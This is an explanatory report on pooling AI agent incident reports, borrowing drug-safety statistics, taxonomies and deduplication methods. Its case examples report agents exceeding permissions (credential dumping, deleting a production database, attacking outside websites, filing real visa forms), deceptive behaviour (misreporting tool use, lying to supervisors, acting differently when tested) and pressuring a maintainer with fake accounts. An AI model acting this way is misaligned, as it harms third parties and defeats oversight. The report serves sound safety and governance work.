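# Pooling AI agent incident data to detect rare dangerous behaviours

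## Why rare agent behaviours are hard to see from one organisation

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permissions that let it act over many steps, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes cause harm that nobody asked for. Pooling incident data means that organisations combine their reports of such events, or at least their counts, so that a behaviour too rare for any one of them to recognise can show up as a pattern. Medicine has pooled reports in this way since the 1960s. Regulators collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects and look for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected. The problem is much the same for agents, but no published study appears to have applied these statistics to agent incidents.

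Uber, the ride-hailing company, logged its first agent session (one stretch of work by an agent for a user) in December 2024 and passed 10,000 sessions a day in October 2025. By 2026 it had more than 200,000 a day, according to *ADR* (Hu, 2026), a conference talk on the system Uber uses to monitor its agents.

### Incidents, near misses and signals

Hu also describes two failures. In one, a user asks an agent to delete folder A, and the agent also deletes a folder named "A B". In the other, an agent cannot log in because a certificate has expired. It should ask the user to log in again, but instead it dumps credentials, finds SSH keys (files that give access to remote machines) and starts exploring Uber's development machines.

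An *incident* is an event in which an agent's action caused harm or broke a limit on what it was allowed to do. Deleting the folder was an incident because it caused harm. The wandering agent's behaviour was also an incident, even if it damaged nothing, provided those machines were off limits. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent might issue a command to delete the wrong folder while running in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that stops the command from reaching the real files.

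*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must actually occur. The OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts "near harm". California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some events that only raise the risk of catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Mature high-risk industries routinely track near misses, but the paper found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. This matters for rare behaviours because if an agent's mistake does damage only one time in twenty, counting only the cases with damage misses most occurrences of the mistake.

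A *signal* is evidence that a *model–behaviour pair*, meaning one model and one type of behaviour, deserves investigation. The term comes from drug safety, where the standard definition requires information suggesting a new and possibly causal link that is likely enough to be worth checking. A signal does not prove cause. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) complain in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that many published drug studies present a statistical excess of reports as if it were a measured risk.

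### What testing before release misses

Developers typically test models on hundreds to thousands of queries before release, but models in use process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes three other weaknesses of pre-release tests. The prompts may not cover every kind of misbehaviour, their writers tend to choose situations where trouble has occurred before, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

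OpenAI's remedy is to take recent real conversations, remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one in its place. The new model gets the same mix of requests as the old one did, with few clues that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of some traditional test sets.

Simulating deployment before release can help find other problems, but it does not reliably detect rare behaviours. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), gives a higher detection threshold for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, at about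 0.003%, or one in 33,000. Even above the threshold, estimates can be far from the actual rate. For example, in a known fault called "calculator hacking", the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

Jones and colleagues use small tests to forecast rare behaviours at larger scale. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a given bad output, including queries that almost never do. The highest of these probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, so they can be extrapolated. When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. This reduces the need to wait for accidents, but the method assumes that test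 queries resemble real ones, and it can only forecast behaviours that someone has already thought to test for.

### The arithmetic

If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each session, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate when no events have been seen, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing none would be less than 5%. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

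An organisation that finds no instances of a behaviour in 100,000 sessions can rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000. The true rate could still be one in a million, or twenty times that. The organisation would need three million clean sessions to lower the bound to one in a million. Even then, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about medical trials, how much a count of zero shows depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for the behaviour.

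Now take a behaviour that really does occur once in a million sessions, and invent a hundred organisations that each run 100,000. When the expected number of cases is *λ*, the chance of exactly *k* cases is very nearly e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!, which gives these figures:

| Who pools | Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation alone | 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.015% |
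| Ten organisations | 1 million | 1 | 63% | 8% |
| A hundred organisations | 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |

Drug safety analysts commonly require at least three reports linking the same drug and reaction before they treat the pair as a statistical signal. A single organisation has about one chance in 6,500 of seeing the behaviour at least three times. Without pooling, only nine or ten of the hundred organisations would see it, nearly all of them just once, and each would have good reason to consider it a freak accident.

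A company as large as Uber does not need other companies' data to detect a behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions, because at 200,000 sessions a day it would encounter a case about every five days. But even Uber would struggle to detect a behaviour that occurs once in a hundred million sessions. It would encounter a case about every 500 days, and less often for any single model, because its staff divide their work among Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and other tools.

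The table's assumptions will not all hold in real deployments. For example, it treats sessions as independent. If cases instead come in bursts of ten, perhaps because one faulty instruction runs repeatedly, the hundred organisations together should expect only one burst, and they have a 37% chance of seeing no cases.

The calculation also assumes that every organisation has the same rate. The pooled total depends only on the average rate, but what it implies for each organisation depends on how the rates vary. Jones and colleagues found that risk often concentrates in the few queries most likely to produce the behaviour, so ten cases in ten million sessions may mean a negligible risk for most members of the pool and a serious one for the two or three whose agents do a particular job.

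The assumption most likely to fail is that someone notices every case and shares it. If only one case in ten reaches the pool, the expected count drops from 10 to 1, and the chance of three or more drops from 99.7% to 8%. A hundred organisations reporting at that rate do no better than ten that report every case. There is reason to expect poor reporting. Hu describes Uber employees who approve more than 50 agent actions in a session, and concludes that this is no longer real oversight. Automatic monitors miss some failures too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of failures.

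### How drug safety came to pool reports

Clinical trials are likewise often too small to reveal rare side effects. Monitoring medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale is called *pharmacovigilance*, and its modern form grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and doctors in more than 50 countries came to prescribe it. It caused severe malformations in an estimated 12,000 infants, of whom 40% died, according to *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*.

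In 1961 an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally found in about 1.5% of babies, had reached as much as 20% among those whose mothers had taken thalidomide. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) treats this letter as the model for the voluntary reports that followed. One attentive doctor can notice an increase that large in his own practice, but if thalidomide had harmed one baby in 50,000, McBride would probably never have seen a second case.

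In 1964, Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a form on which doctors could report suspected drug reactions. Four years later, ten countries began to combine their reports in a World Health Organization programme, which now has more than 170 members. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the programme's operations, writes in *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* that the aim was to alert countries to patterns of harm that "might not be evident from their local data alone". The countries faced the same problem as the hundred organisations in the table.

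These schemes collect *spontaneous reports*, which people send in when they notice a possible problem. Nobody counts cases systematically, and the database has no record of the people who took the drug and stayed well. A thousand reports may mean that a drug is dangerous or only that many people take it, so the FDA, the American regulator, warns users of its own database that "rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports".

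By comparing reports with one another, investigators can spot an unusual pattern without knowing how many sessions each model ran. In an invented example, 2% of all reports about other models concern files deleted outside the task, but for one model the share is 10%. Popularity alone would not explain the difference, because a more popular model would attract more reports of every kind and the share would stay near 2%. The comparison does not measure how often the model deletes files, and the share would also rise if its users stopped reporting their other complaints. But it shows investigators where to look first, which matters when the ten cases that a pool was set up to catch arrive among thousands of reports about other things. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) turned this comparison into a simple ratio.

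### Where agents differ from drugs

A thalidomide tablet from 1961 contained the same substance as one from 1956, so reports about the same product could accumulate for years. AI developers replace or alter their models within weeks or months. The conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came from four successive releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more within a release than between releases, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) make that finding harder to interpret. A pool that needs a year to gather ten cases may therefore be combining cases from several different systems under one name.

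Copies of a model all run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so a fault in one copy is present in all of them. A single well-documented case is therefore more informative to other users than one patient's drug reaction is to other patients, who differ in age, genes and other illnesses. Bursts of incidents are also likely, because one new kind of task or one malicious web page can set off the same fault in thousands of sessions on the same afternoon. Models from different developers can go wrong in similar ways too, and comparing models with one another will not expose a fault that they all have. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, ten days apart in July 2026, that their models had reached the systems of outside companies during tests.

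OpenAI notes that one agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, network responses and temporary glitches. The same model may be harmless in a company that lets it read documents and destructive in one that gives it full access to a production database. An incident report that names only the model therefore leaves out much of what determined the outcome, and analysts will often have to treat the model together with its tools and permissions as the "drug".

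Agent incidents are in some ways easier to measure than drug side effects. A company that logs its sessions knows how much it used each model, so it can sometimes calculate the true rate of an incident where a drug regulator could not.

Investigators can also run a model again, which doctors cannot do with a pregnancy. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer each of 20 prompts 50 million times, a billion replies in total, and so measured behaviours as rare as one in 100,000. This approach takes a lot of computation. With plain repetition, a behaviour with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* runs to appear once, so a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about a million runs. The replies in the study were also at most 50 tokens long (a few dozen words) and involved no tools.

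Re-running an agent also requires recreating its environment. OpenAI uses a second model to simulate the tools. At first, simulated runs passed as real only 11.6% of the time when a judge had to tell them from real ones. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had the original run, the repository as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to outside sources. An outside investigator will rarely have all of these. Williams and colleagues attribute their 21-fold miss on calculator hacking mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, so if a re-run doesn't reproduce a behaviour, the simulation may simply have lacked whatever triggered it.

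## What an agent incident report records and how incidents are counted

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) lists the event as one of 487 records in a catalogue of agent failures.

The story is easy to follow, but before it can be counted, somebody has to decide which system to enter, how to label what that system did, whether to record one event or several, and whether the database already lists the incident under another title. All of these decisions change the counts used in the statistics.

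### What stands for the drug

Besides the model's name, tools and permissions, a record needs to show which safeguards were switched on. Anthropic traced a series of incidents in its cybersecurity tests to three Claude models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All three had safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to released models. According to Elcomsoft, the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was running an internal benchmark after OpenAI had deliberately switched off its refusals on cyberattacks. If such a case is pooled under the model's name alone, it counts against a released product whose safeguards might have prevented it.

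In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what an agent incident report should contain. Their list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, its memory, the origin of any outside data it read, its tools and their versions, its permissions, and any other agents it worked with. They wrote the list for security incidents, in which somebody attacks the agent, but they think it could also serve for incidents that an agent causes by itself.

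Agent incident reports also separate what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have twenty tools and use two, much as Android apps often request more permissions than they use. Reports should also separate the autonomy an agent was designed to have from the autonomy it had in practice, because an agent whose designers expected a human to check each step may work for someone who approves everything. They should also show whose identity the agent used, since a command that is routine under an administrator's login may be a breach under the agent's own account.

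If a pool treats every combination of these details as a separate "drug", its reports are scattered across many categories. In a hypothetical example, ten versions of a model each run with five common sets of tools, and ten reports of one behaviour fall at random among the fifty combinations. The chance that any combination has at least three reports is about 4%, so an analyst who waits for three reports for one combination will almost certainly miss the behaviour.

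Coding reports too coarsely instead makes an excess look smaller, because it averages the affected group with the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 reports, 200 from each of five sets of tools. Files deleted outside the task account for 10% of the reports with one set and 2% with each of the other four, and the share for every other model is also 2%. The model's overall share is then 3.6%, which is 1.8 times that of other models, although its share with the one set of tools is five times theirs.

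Drug databases store more detail than analysts usually use. A reporter gives a brand name and sometimes a batch number, and analysts mostly group reports by active substance, returning to the brand or batch if something looks odd. An agent record could likewise keep the model, version, surrounding software, tools, permissions and safeguards in separate fields. Analysts could then group by any of them, although each extra grouping they try raises the chance of finding an excess of incidents by luck. It would therefore be wise to fix a default grouping beforehand. Model version plus a broad class of permission (can only read, can change files, can publish or spend money) seems a reasonable start.

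Many agents consist of several models working together. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that each part may behave as expected while the fault arises from how the parts interact. Drug reports address this problem by listing every medicine the patient was taking and marking each as suspected, interacting or merely taken at the same time. An agent incident report could list and mark the agent's components in the same way.

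In practice many of these fields will stay empty. Kumar and colleagues include a field for the level of tool access, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. Even the name of the model may be missing at first. When Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July 2026, it did not know which model was used or who was operating the agent. OpenAI identified both five days later.

### What stands for the reaction

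If three doctors describe the same reaction as "felt queasy", "nauseous" and "sick to the stomach", a computer that counts exact phrases will find three reactions with one report each. Drug regulators avoid this by using standard terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which an international council of regulators and drug companies developed in the 1990s. MedDRA organises its terms into five levels. The agent column below is invented because no agreed equivalent exists for AI agents.

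| MedDRA level | Example from MedDRA | Invented example for agents |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | Acting outside the task |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | Unrequested changes to data |
| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | Unrequested deletion |
| Preferred term | Nausea | Folder deleted outside the task |
| Lowest-level term | Feeling queasy | Removed folder with a similar name |

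A coder matches the reporter's words to a lowest-level term, which the dictionary links to the broader terms above it. Analysts usually count by preferred term, which stands for a single medical concept. They can move up a level when reports are few, or use ready-made groups of terms from across the hierarchy, such as all those that might point to a severe allergic reaction. A preferred term can belong to more than one organ class, but totals by class count it only once, under its primary class. The record also keeps the reporter's original words so that someone can recode the case when the dictionary changes.

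MedDRA terms describe what happened to the patient. Separate fields record how serious it was and whether the drug caused it. Most AI taxonomies instead classify why a system failed or what harm followed, the two categories Sidhu and colleagues use. Neither kind helps much in finding a repeated behaviour. A deleted database and a leaked password could both lead to "financial loss", and an agent that deletes the wrong folder in a sandbox causes no loss.

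The closest thing to a shared dictionary for agent incidents may be a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. Kumar and colleagues applied the list to the 451 records within its scope and made 964 category assignments, a little over two per record. One category, "Rogue Agents", covers harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's intended function, which makes it about as specific as the medical category "gastrointestinal disorders". Counting pooled incidents at this level would group the Replit deletion with an agent that lies to its supervisor.

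More specific terms are starting to appear. Anthropic describes case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. It chose concrete acts so that other evaluators could measure similar ones, and the names of these acts would make good preferred terms. Logs are often too specific to use directly, so a person or program has to translate them. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a web agent whose log shows a click on a certain region of the page, where a useful report would record that the agent clicked the "approve" button.

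A dictionary also has to grow without making old counts useless. MedDRA's maintainers release a new version twice a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a taxonomy built around the AI methods of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other". Even in Kumar and colleagues' new scheme, 113 of the 487 records list how the incident began as "other".

### What existing report forms ask for

The European Commission, the OECD, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, have drafted forms or lists of fields for AI incidents in general. Sidhu and colleagues compare these drafts.

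| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | EU database number, serial or batch number, software and firmware versions | Context of use, autonomy, whether several systems interacted | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause; root cause can wait for the final report | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error | Detailed causal categories from the start |
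| Harm | Main types of harm and their severity | Main types of harm and their severity | The same, plus whether the harm can be remedied, whether people could opt out, and how often it occurs |
| People affected | Users | Many groups, including children, trade unions and businesses | Affected individuals and organisations |

The Commission's version numbers are the most useful way to identify the system when counting model–behaviour pairs, and the OECD's questions about autonomy and context add information that version numbers don't capture. CSET's documents describe a model thoroughly, but only as its developer released it, and a company may have set it up differently. A pool would also need a coded field for the behaviour, separate from cause and harm.

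Asking for causes in the first report seems premature. Someone who has just found an empty database rarely knows why it is empty, and the logs that could explain it may take weeks to examine. Sidhu and colleagues propose asking only for suspected causes in early reports, with every answer marked as known, estimated or unknown.

The Commission asks when an incident started, when it ended and when someone detected it, but it doesn't define these moments. The end, for example, could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Two honest reporters can therefore give different dates for the same incident, which makes duplicate reports harder to recognise.

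### One incident or twenty?

Drug safety reports are counted by patient. One person who gets a rash and a fever counts as one report with two reactions, while two people who each get a rash count as two reports. Agent incidents have no patient to count, so the total can change greatly depending on what an analyst counts instead.

*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website after practice environments failed to load. One application dates from May 2026 and the other 19 from August, and the government had processed none of them when the problem was discovered (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). These applications count as 20 incidents if the unit is a form, two if it is an episode, and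 one if it is the underlying fault. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit among the field's open problems.

The State Department has reason to care about all twenty forms, because its staff would have had to deal with each one. But an analyst who wants to know whether a model tends to do this needs evidence from separate occasions. If one broken practice site sent agents to the real one 19 times in August, the nineteenth form adds little to the first. Counting the case as twenty reports would put it past the usual three-report threshold without a report from any other organisation, but counting it as one would leave out its most informative detail, that the failure happened again three months later.

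Two records, one for May and one for August, each with a field for the number of forms, would keep both facts. Adding how many runs encountered the broken site and how many of those filed a form would also help, because nineteen out of nineteen would suggest that the model does this almost whenever it gets the chance, while nineteen out of a thousand would suggest an occasional lapse. The false homicide tip that EconoTimes reports alongside the visa forms needs its own record because it is a different behaviour, even though Anthropic disclosed the two together.

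The same ambiguity affects other cases. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. The technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 evaluation attempts, but AISI's *Incident Report* calls the whole episode an incident. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is a single entry about thousands of agents that posted more than 18,000 messages.

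A total number of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as one incident. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That figure could represent tens of thousands of separate failures, or a few dozen faults that each recurred hundreds of times.

Kumar and colleagues use one record for each event, campaign, coordinated advisory or distinct vulnerability, however many victims or downloads it involved. A vulnerability and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. The visa forms would probably make one record under these rules. This keeps large campaigns from dominating the catalogue, but it also means that an attack on thousands of people counts as much as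 a single lost folder. Kumar and colleagues warn readers not to assume that incidents counted equally were equally harmful.

### Two accounts of one event

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During a third-party alignment evaluation, agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff, but they reached no private data. Because Epoch AI was the target, its evidence starts with the activity on its website. A report by Trajectory Labs would naturally start with the evaluation and the agents' instructions. The two reports could differ in title, dates and even the number of events, so someone unfamiliar with the case might well record them as separate incidents.

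The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how this happens inside a single database. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), an entry from July, covers the intrusion. The September entry on the German wiki also includes an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face. Adding up entries counts the Hugging Face intrusion twice, but merging the two entries would hide the wiki takeover. A curator would have to split the September entry and attach the Hugging Face part to the July one.

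Serious incidents tend to produce the most documents. In October, AISI followed its incident report with a second analysis (AISI, 2026) of why Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic analysed the same behaviour independently. A pool that treated each document as a new report would count this episode three times, and the resulting "signal" would consist entirely of duplicates.

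Drug databases hold too many reports to compare every pair by hand, so software scores how likely two reports are to describe the same case. The original version of vigiMatch, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's method, compares fields such as the patient's age and sex, the country, the date, the drugs and the reactions. Matching values raise the score, and rare ones raise it more. Two reports with the same unusual combination of drugs on the same day are therefore better candidates for review than two that share only the patient's sex and a large country. Disagreement lowers the score, and an empty field leaves it unchanged.

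For a single field, let *p* be the share of all reports that have a given value. Let *c* be the chance that at least one of two reports on the same case has a wrong entry in that field, treating a wrong entry as a random draw from the database. If the two reports agree on that value, the score rises by log₂[(1 − *c*(1 − *p*)) / *p*]. If they disagree, it changes by log₂ *c*, which is negative. If the fields are independent, the total across fields is the base-2 logarithm of how many times more likely this pattern of matches is for true duplicates than for unrelated reports.

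This example uses invented figures for two reports like those on the Hugging Face intrusion, one from the victim with the model field blank and one from the developer with it filled in. Hugging Face is the target in one report in 1,000, unauthorised access is the behaviour in one in 8, and one in 24 comes from the month of the intrusion. With *c* at 10%, the matches on target, behaviour and month score 9.8, 2.9 and 4.4, and the blank model field scores 0. The total of 17.1 means this pattern is about 140,000 times as likely for duplicates as for reports of different incidents.

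Even so, the two reports may not be duplicates. A database of 10,000 reports contains about 50 million pairs. If 500 of those pairs are true duplicates, the odds that any given pair is a duplicate are 100,000 to 1 against. Comparing these two reports changes the odds to about 1.4 to 1 in favour, or 59%, so a person should check them before merging. If the reporters had put the event in different months, the date would score −3.3 instead of 4.4, and the probability would fall below 1%. Report forms that define dates vaguely can therefore cause true duplicates to be missed.

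The method also has trouble with bursts of similar incidents. Nineteen visa forms from the same month, developer and website match in nearly every detail, so software might merge them even if they came from separate runs. Drug databases have similar trouble when one clinic vaccinates many people on one day and several of them report a fever. A unique case number prevents much of this. Sidhu and colleagues propose that whoever receives a first report should give it an identifier, which follow-up reports would then include. An identifier for the agent's session would also help, because the victim and the developer could both include it in their reports if the developer had given it to the victim. Both identifiers are harder to use between organisations that cannot see one another's records.

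### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far to do all of this for agents. They searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Software then suggested links between candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or both vendor and date, and a curator reviewed every link.

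Titles can mislead, as when Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) suggests an attempt and Cross's headline suggests a completed act, though both concern the same forms. After the review, the curator merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Without the merging, the total would have been 24% too high.

Every record needs a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. The team set aside 52 leads that failed this test, and rated 457 records as high-confidence and 30 as medium. In Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the public version, each record has a permanent number, and readers can send in sources, which the curators check under the same rule. A quotation shows that a source made a claim, but the claim may still be false.

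The coding scheme has one field for who acted. This was the agent in 380 records, a human who relied on its output in 36, and nobody beyond a researcher drawing out a response in 2. In another 69 records, the AI system was itself the target. Other fields cover the agent's autonomy, its capabilities, what triggered the event, which safeguards existed and whether they worked. A separate field records whether a real party suffered a real consequence. Replit's deleted database counts as realised harm, but a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data does not, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

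How an event became public turns out to predict almost perfectly whether it involved realised harm:

| How the event surfaced | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The paper's main figures cover the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. The ordinary 95% interval, which assumes that the records are independent, is 20–29%. When Kumar and colleagues resampled the records in groups by website, the interval widened to 15–38%.

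One security research site, embracethered.com, accounts for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share depends heavily on how many demonstrations a few researchers chose to publish, so these increases do not mean that agents are more dangerous.

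The mix of sources also distorts comparisons by autonomy level. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants, 8% on agents that need approval, 24% on semi-autonomous agents and 54% on fully autonomous ones, but the records on more autonomous agents include far more events from the wild and far fewer demonstrations. When the team gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and the steady rise with autonomy disappeared. Some of the cells behind those adjusted figures hold only one or two records, so the figures don't prove that autonomy is harmless.

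The labels are less certain than the percentages make them look. One curator assigned or settled every label, and a second person then checked every record with those labels in view. Reviewers are more likely to accept an answer they can see, so the check could catch slips but couldn't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label. The paper therefore reports no agreement statistic. It flags 113 records in which it is debatable who acted. Depending on how those records are classified, 27% to 42% of all records in which an agent acted involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the catalogue contains.

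Kumar and colleagues decline to calculate a failure rate because they have no count of agents or sessions to divide by. Companies that disclose more look worse, and safeguards that work are seldom reported. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't mention whether a safeguard held. Kumar and colleagues also rule out ranking vendors, and recommend using the registry to find gaps in tests. For example, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, involve an attacker, while the registry has 92 failures with no attacker.

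If analysts compare reports only with one another, as drug safety analysts do, they don't need a count of sessions, but their results still depend on who publishes. If one researcher posts 75 demonstrations of the same trick against a few products, those products will show an excess of reports about that trick, even if their users never encounter it.

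## Who reports agent incidents, to whom, and under what protection

Most agent incidents that became public in 2026 were disclosed voluntarily. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, attributes these disclosures to outside researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that agents had broken into. EU and California laws already require some reports, but the brief doesn't credit them with revealing any of the recent cases. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, also find that companies decide how, when and what to report.

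A pool could still draw on several channels, some compulsory and some voluntary.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | National authorities where appropriate; no routine publication |
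| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | The authority informs the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Other officials; an anonymised annual summary |
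| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual reports by the office |

Under both EU articles, an incident is "serious" if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", which a code of practice signed by many large developers defines as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

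Article 55 has applied since August 2025. Article 73 covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, and it will apply later. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, July 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Even after those dates, an agent that writes code or organises files will usually fall outside Article 73.

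The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers an unreleased model that escapes during a test. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, according to GovAI, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

California's law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

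- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

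Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The state must also accept reports from members of the public, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. Separately, large developers send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

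Little of this could be pooled. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The annual summary, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, without the model names needed to count model–behaviour pairs.

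New York's definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the main difference for a developer is New York's shorter deadline. Both states put the duty to report on the company that trained the model, so Uber has no duty under either law to report what its agents do. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that freely available models make this gap urgent. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn what someone else's agent did with it.

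### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

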